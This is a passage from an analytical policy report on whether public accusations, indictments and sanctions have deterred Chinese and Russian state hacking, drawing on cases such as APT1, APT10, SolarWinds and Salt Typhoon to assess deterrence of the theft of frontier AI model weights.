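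Even a firm identification may not settle whether to punish. Hugging Face's chief executive said OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A government whose agents had copied an American model could also deny malicious intent, and investigators would then have to find out whether anyone had ordered the theft.

### Observations that would tell the models apart

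Counting attacks is a poor test of deterrence, because better detection raises the count even if the real number is falling.

If hacking by one state makes other suspects less likely to be blamed, an increase in Chinese hacking of AI companies should be followed by more hacking from other states, and more of those states should imitate Chinese tools. Neither should happen if each state responds only to the threats against it. A shared cause, such as a more valuable model, could also make every state hack more, so imitation would be stronger evidence of this effect than the increase in hacking.

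How carefully a state hides is also evidence of whether it fears identification. A state that does should work harder to disguise itself when it learns that its victim has got better at attribution. If it doesn't, it probably considers itself invulnerable in Edwards and colleagues' sense, and further improvements in attribution are unlikely to deter it. Disguise alone is weaker evidence of fear, since spies also hide to keep their access.

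Researchers could test whether claims of strength deter attackers by looking for a change in attacks after a government announced new powers to retaliate but before it used them. They would find it hard to rule out that the attackers had learned about the government's real capabilities some other way.

The most useful cases for weights would be those where a defector or a leaked document suddenly proved what a government already suspected. If the government then punished the thief, it had probably held back because of doubt, and better attribution could raise r as well as q. If it still did nothing, the obstacle was probably political. Comparing how the government treats weak and powerful states when the evidence is equally good would help to confirm this.

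## Did public accusations reduce Chinese hacking for commercial secrets?

People who think public accusations deter hacking most often cite China's behaviour between 2013 and 2016. After two years of accusations, China promised in 2015 to stop hacking American companies for commercial gain, and a security firm found that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen by about 90 per cent. But the fall began more than a year before the promise, and by 2018 American officials said the theft had resumed.

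### From the first report to the agreement

A private American security firm, Mandiant, made the first detailed accusation. Its report *APT1* (2013) traced years of hacking to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled group that keeps coming back.) *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013) counted 141 victims since 2006 and announced the release of 3,000 technical clues to help other companies find the intruders. China called the accusation unfounded. The unit reduced its activity and changed some of its tools, but in May Mandiant told the *New York Times* that the unit was back to 60 or 70 per cent of its earlier level.

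Barack Obama planned to raise the hacking with Xi Jinping at a summit that June. The same week, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about American spying, which made it harder for Obama to complain.

On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398 with 31 crimes against five companies and a trade union. According to the department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, one officer stole designs for nuclear plant pipework from Westinghouse while it was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company. The unit also had an officer build a secret database on the steel industry for another state-owned company. These details set the case apart from ordinary spying by showing that specific businesses stood to gain, but the indictment did not name those businesses, and the United States never sanctioned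 them.

On 1 April 2015, Obama signed the order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers. At the end of August, with Xi due in Washington in September, the press reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies and individuals. China sent its security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of talks. On 16 September, Obama called the theft of commercial secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

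Nine days later, Obama announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal commercial secrets (White House, 2015). The two countries also promised to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with investigations, and they set up regular high-level talks. The agreement was not legally binding, and Obama did not impose the sanctions.

### What FireEye counted

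The main evidence of a decline comes from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, a security firm that had bought Mandiant, reviewed 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. It found 262 break-ins between February 2013 and May 2016, 182 of them at American organisations and the rest in 25 other countries. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports more than 70 break-ins in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016.

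Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) presented the decline as a sign that China was keeping its promise. FireEye was more careful, because its data showed the decline starting in mid-2014, about a year before Xi's visit. The count dropped further just before the visit, and FireEye suspected that China had arranged this to avoid embarrassment.

FireEye's monthly figures count active break-ins, so an intruder who stayed in a network for ten months would appear in ten monthly totals. That is how a single month could have more than 70 when the whole period had only 262. The monthly count can fall because hackers break in less often or because victims remove them sooner.

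The counts for the last few months are also probably too low. Mandiant's figures for 2015 show that intruders had typically been inside a network for 146 days before anyone found them, so many break-ins from the spring of 2016 would still have been undiscovered when FireEye published its report in June. The counts for late 2014 are much less affected, since FireEye had more than a year to learn about those break-ins. But FireEye was gaining customers, which should have pushed the count up. So the decline was probably real, although 90 per cent overstates it.

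American intelligence supports this conclusion. Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, told Congress in May 2017 that Chinese hacking was continuing, but at a much lower level than before the agreement.

FireEye gave examples of break-ins at 13 companies between the agreement and its report. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them. FireEye did not report seeing business files leave any of the 13 networks, though intruders at two companies had begun collecting files or preparing to remove them. The files concerned technology used in American military projects at one company and navigation software at the other. FireEye noted that navigation technology is equally useful to an army or a company, so it could not tell whether such thefts were commercial without knowing who used the data.

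### Why the count fell

Several events in China and the United States happened at about the same time, and some came too late to have started the decline in hacking.

| Possible cause | When it happened | Could it have started the decline in mid-2014? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant's exposure of Unit 61398 | February 2013 | Only after a long delay |
| Charges against five officers | May 2014 | Yes |
| Xi's anti-corruption campaign | From early 2013 | Yes, if it took about a year to reach the hackers |
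| Threat of sanctions | April to September 2015 | No, but it could have prolonged the decline |
| Army reorganisation | Formally December 2015 | Only through earlier preparations |
| Hackers who were harder to detect | Gradually | Yes, without any fall in theft |

The timing suggests that public exposure alone did not reduce the hacking. FireEye still counted more than 70 active break-ins 14 months after Mandiant named Unit 61398. A report could make an individual group change its habits, though. After a report exposed one of its tools in late 2014, one group replaced many of the tools it had relied on since 2009, but it kept breaking into companies.

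The indictment fits the timing much better, because the count started falling within weeks of it. FireEye thought that Beijing had probably taken the charges more seriously than American sceptics did. But FireEye did not see many groups change course together, as they should have if Chinese leaders had ordered their hackers to stop. One group went on attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools until June 2016. Another stopped attacking American organisations but used hacked American servers to break into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan.

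If American threats caused the fall in break-ins, American companies should also have seen a faster fall than others. FireEye's graph combines all the victims, so it can't show whether they did. A similar fall in both groups would suggest that the main cause was inside China.

The anti-corruption campaign would explain the uneven pattern. FireEye's 72 groups included soldiers, contractors, criminals and patriotic volunteers, and the government probably did not control them all equally. Some people were using state resources for their own purposes, and a crackdown on them would have reduced hacking in many countries without affecting officially approved operations. The timing also fits, since Xi began the campaign in early 2013 and took charge of a new central body for internet security in February 2014. The army reorganisation that put its hackers under a new Strategic Support Force came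 at the end of 2015, after most of the decline.

The accusations may have helped Xi do this, as Goldsmith argued in a 2016 article cited in *Attribution by Indictment*. Chinese leaders could learn from a detailed American indictment which of their own units were working for companies on the side, or use it as a reason to discipline those units. If so, the accusations reduced only theft that the leadership already wanted to stop. That would not help much with frontier weights, because the theft of something so valuable would probably have official approval.

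The move to stealthier hackers is the least encouraging explanation. In November 2015 the *Washington Post* reported that, after the indictments, China had shifted commercial hacking from the army to the Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service. The ministry's hackers were generally better at avoiding detection than the army's, whose clumsiness had made the army easy to accuse. FireEye's count would have fallen as the ministry took over, even if it stole as much as the army had.

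### What the count missed

In December 2018 the Justice Department charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two members of the hacking group APT10. The department's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* describes them as employees of a Tianjin company, Huaying Haitai, who worked with the Ministry of State Security's local bureau. Prosecutors alleged that the group had hacked more than 45 technology companies and American government agencies in a campaign that began in 2006. A later campaign, under way by 2014, targeted managed service providers, which run other organisations' computer systems remotely.

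The hackers allegedly broke into a provider, stole its administrators' passwords and used them to enter its clients' networks. They then packed up the data they wanted and took it out through other hacked computers. They reached companies in at least 12 countries, including a bank, a biotechnology firm and a mining company. The allegations have not been tested at trial, but if they are right, APT10 was running this campaign while FireEye's count of break-ins was falling sharply. That count was also a poor guide to how much the hackers stole, since breaking into one provider could give them access to many clients.

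Frontier developers that rent computing power face a similar risk, because an intruder might reach their weights through the company that runs the data centre.

The APT10 charges were easier to prove than those of 2014. In the earlier case, prosecutors accused the army officers of economic espionage and trade secret theft. They charged Zhu and Zhang only with conspiracy to commit computer intrusions, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and identity theft, so they did not need to prove that the hackers meant to help a Chinese company. The Justice Department still accused China of breaking the 2015 agreement, according to DW's *US charges Chinese nationals with hacking* (2018).

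Other evidence had also suggested that China was breaking the 2015 agreement. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with stealing business information, after China gave no meaningful response to a request for the kind of help it had promised in 2015. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative, the government's chief trade negotiator, found that Chinese hackers were still breaking into American companies in ways that matched China's industrial policy. This finding was part of the legal case for American tariffs that year. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement.

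The visible lull had therefore lasted from the middle of 2014 until about 2017. Some of the most serious thefts continued throughout it.

### Did the indictments fail?

*The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2018) called the strategy a "magnificent failure" when judged by its stated aims. The charges embarrassed a few hackers and kept them from travelling, while China gained secrets worth billions of dollars. Goldsmith and Williams doubted that such small penalties could change such a valuable national policy. They attributed the apparent slowdown in hacking mainly to better concealment and to Xi's control of freelancers.

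Goldsmith and Williams also thought accusations could do harm. When a government announces a theft but does not respond effectively, other states learn that its defences are poor and that it is unable or unwilling to retaliate. Secret retaliation cannot correct this impression among states that don't know about it. The argument is plausible, but they did not identify a state that started hacking because it had seen China get away with it.

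Their best evidence is that by the end of 2018 the US Treasury had imposed sanctions for hacking by Iran, North Korea and Russia, but never for commercial theft by China. According to a *Washington Post* report they cite, the Trump administration considered sanctions over APT10, but Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin blocked them to protect trade talks. Sanctions would also have exposed American companies that depended on the Chinese market to retaliation. In the thief's inequality, the chance of identification (q) was high and the chance of serious punishment (r) was close to zero.

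Goldsmith and Williams admitted that they could not see what secret operations were achieving, and that the tariffs might be a severe punishment for theft. But Trump had also linked the tariffs to the trade deficit and many other complaints, so China could not expect to escape them just by giving up hacking.

Bund (2020), in *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, replied that indictments are meant not only to deter China's leaders but also to warn companies, give allies evidence, and prepare the ground for sanctions or export restrictions. An American official told a conference in 2020 that prosecutors bring such charges only when they think they could prove them to a jury with unclassified evidence. Allies without good intelligence services may find such charges more persuasive than a bare accusation. After the APT10 charges, at least 13 other governments issued supporting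 statements, at least six of them in countries the group had targeted.

In July 2020, the European Union went beyond statements and sanctioned Zhang Shilong and Huaying Haitai. The sanctions are good evidence for Bund's point about allies, since American prosecutors had publicly identified both. The EU also punished APT10 financially before the United States did.

Bund also cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that Chinese groups reacted more to indictments than Russian, Iranian or North Korean groups did. APT1, APT3 and APT10 all stopped operating, at least in their original form, after prosecutors or researchers described what they did. This does not show that theft fell, because their members may have joined other groups and the ministry could hire replacements, though rebuilding a team takes time.

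The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Bund accepts that the 2014 charges won at best a "temporary reprieve" from army hacking before the ministry took over. He adds that Chinese companies were meanwhile buying Western firms, another way to get technology. Williams judged indictments by whether they deter hacking. He repeated the criticism in Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers*, after prosecutors charged four army officers in February 2020 with hacking the credit agency Equifax, and noted that the officers would almost certainly never stand trial.

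By then such cases were routine. *Persistent Enforcement* (2020) counts 23 further sets of charges, against people from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria. A few defendants get caught. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman charged in 2014 with helping to steal military aircraft designs, was arrested in Canada and pleaded guilty in 2016.

### More accusers and heavier penalties

The joint accusation over Microsoft Exchange on 19 July 2021 was the broadest against China until then. Microsoft had disclosed in March that Chinese hackers were exploiting flaws in the software. Other groups soon did the same, and the attacks affected tens of thousands of organisations. The United States blamed hackers linked to the Ministry of State Security and unsealed charges against three of the ministry's officers and another hacker over an earlier campaign, but it did not impose sanctions.

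In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese man accused of taking part in the Exchange campaign, when he arrived in Milan. He was the first person accused of the hacking to be taken into custody, more than four years after the campaign, and the arrest depended on his decision to travel.

The best-known Chinese campaigns since then have had little to do with trade secrets. In May 2023 Microsoft and several governments described Volt Typhoon, a group that had broken into American infrastructure, including on the Pacific island of Guam. American agencies said in February 2024 that the hackers had been in some networks for at least five years and were preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. China publicly dismissed the charge as an American invention. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials indirectly acknowledged the campaign at a private meeting in Geneva that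 December, and that the Americans took their remarks as a warning about Taiwan. If China did want the United States to know what it could do, a public accusation would not shame it.

In the Salt Typhoon operation, which became public in the autumn of 2024, hackers broke into American telephone companies. They could collect records of who had called whom, and they targeted the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the election campaign. This was the kind of political espionage that American intelligence chiefs had called legitimate after the theft of federal personnel files.

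Neither campaign broke the 2015 promise, because neither aimed to give Chinese companies a competitive advantage. They are therefore weak evidence about whether accusations reduce commercial theft, but they do show how the United States treats China when it knows who was responsible and the harm is serious.

On 17 January 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, a Chinese company that it said was directly involved in the hacking group Salt Typhoon. Such sanctions do little damage to a contractor whose main customer is the Chinese state.

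The hacking continued. On 27 August agencies from 13 countries published a joint advisory that linked the hacking to Juxinhe and two other Chinese companies and explained how to find the intruders. The FBI said that the hackers had hit at least 200 American organisations and been active in 80 countries. The advisory was probably useful to telephone companies, but it added no penalty.

In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Trump administration had shelved plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon. Officials did not want to upset the trade truce that Trump and Xi had reached in October, after China threatened to restrict supplies of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Mnuchin had made the same choice in 2018. By 2025 more allies backed Washington's accusations and the public evidence was arguably better, but China had found a more effective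 way to retaliate.

In January 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Salt Typhoon had got into email systems used by the staff of congressional committees. European governments were by then somewhat more willing to act. Britain sanctioned two Chinese firms, i-Soon and Integrity Technology Group, in December 2025 for hacking other countries, and the European Union did the same in March 2026. The US government, however, held off in 2026 on blacklisting Chinese firms it accused of copying American AI models.

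Chinese hackers have also kept stealing from companies. In September 2025, Google's security researchers reported that hackers they linked to China had broken into American law firms, software companies and other businesses. The hackers went undetected for an average of 393 days. At technology companies, which are similar targets to AI developers, they were after source code and other intellectual property, perhaps to find flaws they could use to break into the networks of the companies' customers.

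### What the threat added

Between February 2013 and September 2015, the evidence against China improved only a little, because Mandiant had already identified the army unit, its building and some of its hackers. The threatened penalty changed much more, from bad publicity to criminal charges and then to sanctions on companies. China made its promise less than a month after the press reported the planned sanctions. The threat of sanctions therefore explains the promise better than any improvement in the evidence does, though it cannot explain a decline in hacking that began in 2014.

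The threat still depended on attribution, and the evidence made China's denials less useful. But by 2015 the United States had enough evidence to act, and more would probably have made little difference.

The threat also met Schelling's condition that punishment should depend on what the target does. Xi could avoid the sanctions, and save a state visit that mattered to him, by making a promise that fitted his own plans for controlling the army. He has not had a similar option since 2018. Tariffs and chip restrictions now punish China for many things at once, so it cannot expect them to end if it stops stealing. Bund warned in 2020 that cutting Chinese firms off from American suppliers would leave China with less to lose and more reason to steal technology it could no longer buy.

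Even a repeat of the 2015 success might not protect model weights. FireEye concluded that Chinese hacking had become less frequent but "more focused, calculated", and the hackers still targeted semiconductor firms, among others. Libicki had predicted that spies under pressure would respond in much this way.

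## Did public accusations restrain Russian hacking, and what do studies across cases find?

Chinese break-ins fell after 2014, whatever the cause, but Russia's intelligence services have kept hacking even though Western governments have repeatedly accused them since 2016, usually penalizing them too. The accusations covered three kinds of operation, and Russia's later conduct differs between them. Sabotage destroys data or shuts down equipment. Interference uses stolen or false material to influence another country's politics. Espionage collects information quietly, and stealing model weights would nearly always be espionage.

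| Russian operation | Kind | First official accusation | Main penalties | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and leaking of Democratic emails, 2016 | Interference | October 2016 | Expulsions and sanctions, December 2016; charges, July 2018 | Leak of French campaign emails in 2017, but no leak on the same scale in the American election of 2020 |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Sabotage | February 2018 | Sanctions, March 2018; charges, October 2020 | No comparable worldwide damage, but repeated attacks on Ukraine |
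| SolarWinds, 2020 | Espionage | January 2021, formally in April | Expulsions and sanctions, April 2021 | New attacks by the same group, reported six weeks later |

### The 2016 election

On 7 October 2016 the American government accused Russia's leaders of directing the theft of Democratic emails. Later that day WikiLeaks began publishing emails that Russian hackers had stolen in March from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, and it kept publishing them until the election. The accusation came too late to prevent the theft, and an accusation over stolen weights would probably come too late as well.

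Barack Obama did not penalize Russia until 29 December 2016, when he expelled 35 Russian officials, closed two Russian compounds, and sanctioned the military intelligence service (GRU) and the main security service (FSB). Russian hackers do not seem to have paused. *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), a Columbia SIPA student study of how hacking groups react to exposure, records an attack on Norwegian ministries the next month. The attackers were APT29, a group that Dutch intelligence has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. In May 2017, two days before the French presidential election, thousands of emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign appeared online. American prosecutors later charged GRU officers with hacking the campaign.

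In July 2018 prosecutors charged twelve GRU officers with hacking Democratic emails. A Columbia SIPA study found that APT28, the GRU's best-known hacking group, then stopped work for about three months. But researchers found APT28 using a new tool in September, according to the same study, so the pause may have been shorter or only partial. Later that year the group attacked think tanks. From November 2019 it targeted employees of Burisma, the Ukrainian gas company on whose board Joe Biden's son had sat.

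Exposure did some harm to the GRU. *Persistent Enforcement*, a study of criminal charges by Garrett Hinck and Tim Maurer, describes how the investigative group Bellingcat compiled a list of 305 apparent GRU personnel after governments named the officers caught outside the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. Bellingcat used those names and a vehicle register. But public shaming had also provoked Russia into hacking the people who were shaming it. Hinck and Maurer point out that the officers were targeting the watchdog while it was investigating a poisoning in England that Western governments blamed on Russia, and that GRU hackers had also broken into the agencies that exposed doping by Russian athletes.

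The best evidence of restraint comes from the 2020 American election. US intelligence concluded that Russia had again tried to influence voters but, unlike in 2016, had made no persistent effort to get into election systems. Nobody published stolen emails on the earlier scale either. The charges and sanctions may have contributed, as may better security and US Cyber Command, which cut off a Russian propaganda company's internet access on the day of the 2018 congressional elections. Russia had also found an easier method: feeding allegations about Biden to Americans close to Donald Trump. These changes overlapped, so nobody can say how much each one mattered.

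### Sabotage in Ukraine and beyond

NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017, and the White House estimated that it did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. When Britain, the United States and other governments blamed the Russian military in February 2018, the White House promised "international consequences". A month later the Treasury sanctioned Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, which had already been under American sanctions since 2016.

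Hinck and Maurer were puzzled in May 2020 that the United States had still charged nobody over such a clear violation of international norms, and suspected that it was protecting intelligence sources. That October, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU unit known as Sandworm over NotPetya, blackouts in Ukraine, the hack of Macron's campaign and the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics. No country is known to have arrested any of the six.

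Russia has not released another program that did as much damage to bystanders as NotPetya. It may have had reasons other than the public accusations, though, because NotPetya probably spread further than the GRU intended and hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft.

The charges did not stop Sandworm from attacking Ukraine. In April 2022 it tried to black out part of the Ukrainian grid, and in October it caused a power cut during missile strikes. In December 2023 it crippled Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator. CybersecAsia reports that between October 2024 and March 2025 the group stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian energy companies, using a new data-destroying program. But a government that is bombing power stations has no reason to worry about a criminal charge for hacking them, so these attacks are weak evidence of what accusations can do in peacetime.

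Many officials expected Russia to launch destructive cyberattacks on infrastructure in NATO countries after the sanctions of 2022, but few occurred. Fear of a military response explains this better than fear of prosecution. This explanation fits Lindsay's argument that deterrence works best against the most serious attacks.

That restraint may be weakening. In late December 2025, hackers damaged control equipment at Polish wind and solar farms and got into a large heating plant, but did not cut off anyone's power. The security firm ESET suspected Sandworm, while Poland's response team pointed to a group linked to the FSB. Investigators could be confident about the country even though they disagreed about the agency. Britain and its allies eventually blamed the FSB. According to Teiss' *UK and EU cyber sanctions raise pressure on Russian threat actors*, Britain and the European Union then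 imposed their first joint package of cyber sanctions on 24 people and organisations, including GRU members and criminals accused of working for the Russian state.

### SolarWinds and the doubts about punishing spies

The SolarWinds operation is the closest Russian parallel to weight theft. SVR hackers hid a back door in an update to network-management software from the American company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers ignored most of these customers but used the back door to spy on nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies for months, until the security firm FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020.

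American agencies said in January 2021 that the SolarWinds hackers were probably Russian and seemed to be gathering intelligence. On 15 April the Biden administration formally blamed the SVR, expelled ten Russian officials, sanctioned six Russian technology companies, and barred American banks from buying new Russian government bonds directly. These penalties were also for Russian interference in the 2020 election, so Moscow could not tell how much of the punishment was for SolarWinds.

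Several people with experience in intelligence or cyber policy doubted that the United States should punish Russia at all. Jack Goldsmith, who co-wrote the critique of the Chinese indictments, argued in December 2020 that the United States had no principled basis for complaint because it also breaks into foreign governments' networks on a huge scale. Paul Kolbe, a former CIA officer, made much the same argument in the *New York Times*. In 2021 Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, and Ian Ward added that the Russians had been fairly careful, disabling the back door in most of the networks they did not want to spy on. The Chinese hackers who attacked Microsoft Exchange that year, by contrast, left thousands of servers open to criminals.

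The administration replied that SolarWinds was more than ordinary spying. Anne Neuberger, the White House official in charge of the response, said that access on such a scale could have turned into disruption. The White House also objected that thousands of private companies had to pay to check and repair their systems. These are reasonable grounds for treating SolarWinds differently, but they would not cover a spy who quietly copied one developer's weights. That theft could be far more valuable than anything taken through SolarWinds, but it would not burden bystanders or threaten disruption. Washington would need a different justification, such as the harm to a private company or the danger of the model itself.

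The penalties had no visible effect on the SVR. In late May 2021, six weeks after the announcement, Microsoft reported that the same group had sent malicious emails to about 3,000 accounts at more than 150 organisations. In October it said the group had attacked more than 140 technology resellers and service providers since May. In late 2023 the hackers got into the email of Microsoft executives and used what they found there to reach some of the company's source code. A group that can reach source code this way might well be able to reach model weights.

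More recent accusations have also named services that governments had punished before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Cyber Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals* notes that France publicly blamed the GRU for the first time in April 2025, eight years after the Macron leak. In May, American and European agencies said that the GRU's Unit 26165 had been spying since 2022 on companies that deliver aid to Ukraine. Prosecutors had charged officers of the unit in 2018. In July, Britain sanctioned 18 GRU officers and three of the service's units, according to Chatham House's *Holding cyber proxies to account* (2026), which also finds that the European Union has underused its own sanctions because its members have struggled to agree.

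Russia may therefore have shown some restraint in sabotage and election interference, but outsiders can see none in its espionage. This is what one would expect if Moscow fears retaliation for damage but assumes other governments will tolerate spying.

### Why restraint is hard to see

Outsiders cannot count the operations that a spy agency considered and dropped. Researchers therefore look for a fall in the hacking they can detect, but an accusation can also change the share of hacking they detect.

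Suppose a group breaks into 100 organisations in a year and investigators notice 40 of the break-ins. A government then exposes the group's tools. The hackers replace them and break into another 100 organisations the next year, but investigators notice only 20. The number of detected break-ins has halved, although the number of actual break-ins has not changed. Exposure can also make hacking appear to increase, because defenders who read a description of the tools may find old break-ins they had missed.

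APT29 shows how misleading an apparent lull in hacking can be. The group seemed to go quiet after early 2017, and an analyst writing in 2018 might have credited the publicity about the American election. In October 2019, ESET reported that the group had never stopped and had been using four new families of malicious software, at least one of them since September 2016. Avgetidis, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2025) note in *From Concealment to Exposure* that state hacking campaigns stay hidden for much longer than ordinary cybercrime.

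A group can also vanish because its members have moved, which Columbia SIPA thought had probably happened with the Chinese groups APT1 and APT10. An Iranian group went quiet after a security firm exposed it in 2014, and hackers with similar interests, labelled OilRig, appeared the following autumn. According to Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies*, analysts at the defence company BAE Systems suspected that they were partly the same people but could not confirm it. Saha (2025), in *Advanced Persistent Threats*, found that most hacking groups have no distinctive pattern of behaviour, which makes it hard to recognise one that has changed its tools. Some groups also disguise themselves as others. British officials found the Russian group Turla using tools and access that it had taken from Iranian hackers, so an analyst could easily have counted its break-ins as Iranian.

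Even a real lull in hacking after an accusation may have a different cause. A study of ten years of public reports on state hacking, summarised by the Internet Society, found that activity often follows elections, wars and disasters. Hackers who targeted an election have less to do once it is over, which is also when governments tend to publish their findings.

Criminal charges take so long to prepare that it is even harder to tell from the timing whether they deterred later hacking. The charges over the Democratic emails came about 20 months after the operation they described had ended. In October 2018 prosecutors unsealed charges against Chinese intelligence officers and their hackers over thefts that had ended in May 2015. If hacking of that kind was rare in 2019, the charges are unlikely to be the reason.

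### What criminal charges have achieved

In *Persistent Enforcement*, Hinck and Maurer tried to assess American charges as a whole. They covered 24 cases from 2014 onwards, involving 93 defendants, in which prosecutors alleged, or Hinck and Maurer had reason to suspect, that a foreign state was behind the hacking or online influence. They recorded the country, the alleged crime, the victims and any accompanying sanctions, then examined what happened in each country.

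They concluded that charges do not seem to harm states enough to make them stop. Police had arrested only 6 per cent of the defendants, or about six people, and no case named a senior official. Charges did more against hired hackers than against intelligence officers. Karim Baratov, who had helped FSB officers break into Yahoo accounts, lived in Canada. Police arrested him there and an American court sentenced him to five years in prison, while the FSB officers remained in Russia.

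Hinck and Maurer therefore compare the charges to the policing of organised crime, which reduces the gains from crime but is not expected to end it. John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division when the policy began, has said that criminal action alone "was never the strategy" (FCW, *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle*, 2019).

The study is a careful history, but it has no comparison group and no count of break-ins before and after each case. Its conclusion rests on the fact that Russian and Chinese hacking continued. This shows that charges did not end the hacking, but not whether there would have been more without them.

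Hinck and Maurer, like Bateman, worry that once accusations become routine, silence about an operation may look like permission. Other governments might draw that conclusion if the United States charged people over lesser thefts but stayed silent about a theft of model weights.

Nguyen (2022) is more optimistic in *Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles, on American hacking charges against people whose countries would not extradite them. Nguyen calls these "bare indictments", since a trial is very unlikely, and argues that they can still deter by branding a hacker and the hacker's government as criminals. The effect should depend on what the hackers want. Those seeking status lose it, and thrill-seekers may decide that the excitement is no longer worth it, but people who hack for money can ignore the shame.

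Case studies from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia broadly supported this. Chinese army hackers, whom Nguyen considers prestige-seekers, cut back after the 2014 charges, while North Korean hackers raising money for their government carried on. There were exceptions. Charges against Russian state hackers did not stop disinformation campaigns, and charges against the Chinese group APT40 in 2021 failed to deter even with the support of an international coalition.

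Nguyen has to infer motives from behaviour, which weakens the approach. Two Iranians charged in November 2018 had used a program called SamSam to lock the computers of American hospitals and cities, and had collected about $6 million in ransom. Their attacks stopped after the charges, which fits the theory only because Nguyen classes them as thrill-seekers. Most people would say they did it for the money. The theory becomes hard to disprove if a researcher assigns motives already knowing which hackers stopped.

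Weight theft would be just as hard to classify. Nguyen treats industrial spying by the Chinese army as prestige-seeking, because China's leaders regard scientific and business success as signs of national standing. Stealing a frontier model to strengthen the country's AI research would presumably also count as prestige-seeking, so charges should be able to deter it, but they should do little to deter stealing the same model for a company to sell, which would be profit-seeking.

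Nguyen also argues that the threat of economic sanctions deters better than the sanctions themselves, because a hacker who is already under sanctions has less to fear from a new charge. The Chinese case supports this, since Obama threatened sanctions in 2015 but never imposed them. The GRU, by contrast, was already under sanctions when prosecutors charged its officers in 2018.

### Sanctions

Studies of sanctions tend to miss the cases in which a threat worked. *Fighting cyber attacks with sanctions*, which compares responses to state hacking, includes only cases where a government imposed sanctions. It therefore leaves out the 2015 threat against China, which may be the best example of a successful threat. Counting only the sanctions that governments had to impose makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

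The British defence institute RUSI asked officials and specialists from Britain, the United States and Europe what sanctions had achieved, and they thought the results varied a good deal. Some intelligence officers win praise or protection at home after being sanctioned, as DIGIT reports, while criminal groups have suffered real disruption. According to Help Net Security's *Sanctions won't stop cyberattacks, but they can still "bite"*, the specialists thought it best to target the companies that hackers rely on, such as hosting providers, technology suppliers and contractors with business abroad. For stolen weights, the target might be the cloud company that runs the model. These findings are opinions rather than measurements, and some of the people consulted were officials who had worked on sanctions.

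In a separate RUSI review of the research, *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*, Hurel and Mott (2025) conclude more cautiously that it remains unclear whether deterrence measures have made attacks less frequent, smaller or less severe.

### What hackers do when their tools become public

The most detailed measurements come from *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, 2025). The study compared technical clues that two leading security firms had published, such as internet addresses and domain names, with a year of traffic records from several government networks. The records showed when hackers had used each address, both before and after the firms published it.

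More than 98 per cent of the clues never appeared in the traffic. Of those that did, 81 per cent appeared only before publication. The typical clue was last seen 27 days before the security firm sent it to customers. So in most cases, publication could not have forced hackers to abandon an address, because they had already stopped using it.

After publication, the chance of seeing the average clue on a given day fell by 3.2 percentage points. A simpler calculation, which didn't account for differences between clues and between dates, put the fall at 16 points. Even the smaller figure may overstate the effect, since use of the addresses was already declining before publication.

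Bouwman and colleagues suggest that hackers may change addresses so quickly because they expect exposure. Spammers learned to do this years ago, when email companies kept blocking their servers. If hackers do expect exposure, the general risk of it makes hacking somewhat more work, but any one disclosure adds little. This would also explain why APT29 took only 26 days to rewrite one of its tools after a security firm described it in 2014.

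The study is much better evidence about hackers' habits than about public accusations. The security firms sent the clues to paying customers and often did not say which country was responsible. Only 16 of the roughly 248,000 clues in the main analysis were labeled as espionage, so the results may mostly describe criminals. Some of the matches were probably innocent traffic. And when a spy stops using an internet address, that does not mean the spying has stopped.

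### Data that would settle the question

The cleanest test would be an experiment. Bouwman and colleagues point out that security firms could choose at random which clues to publish, then compare how hackers treated the published and unpublished ones. This would leave some customers exposed to attacks the firms knew about. Randomly delaying publication by a few weeks would do less harm, but it would still test only whether hackers change their tools.

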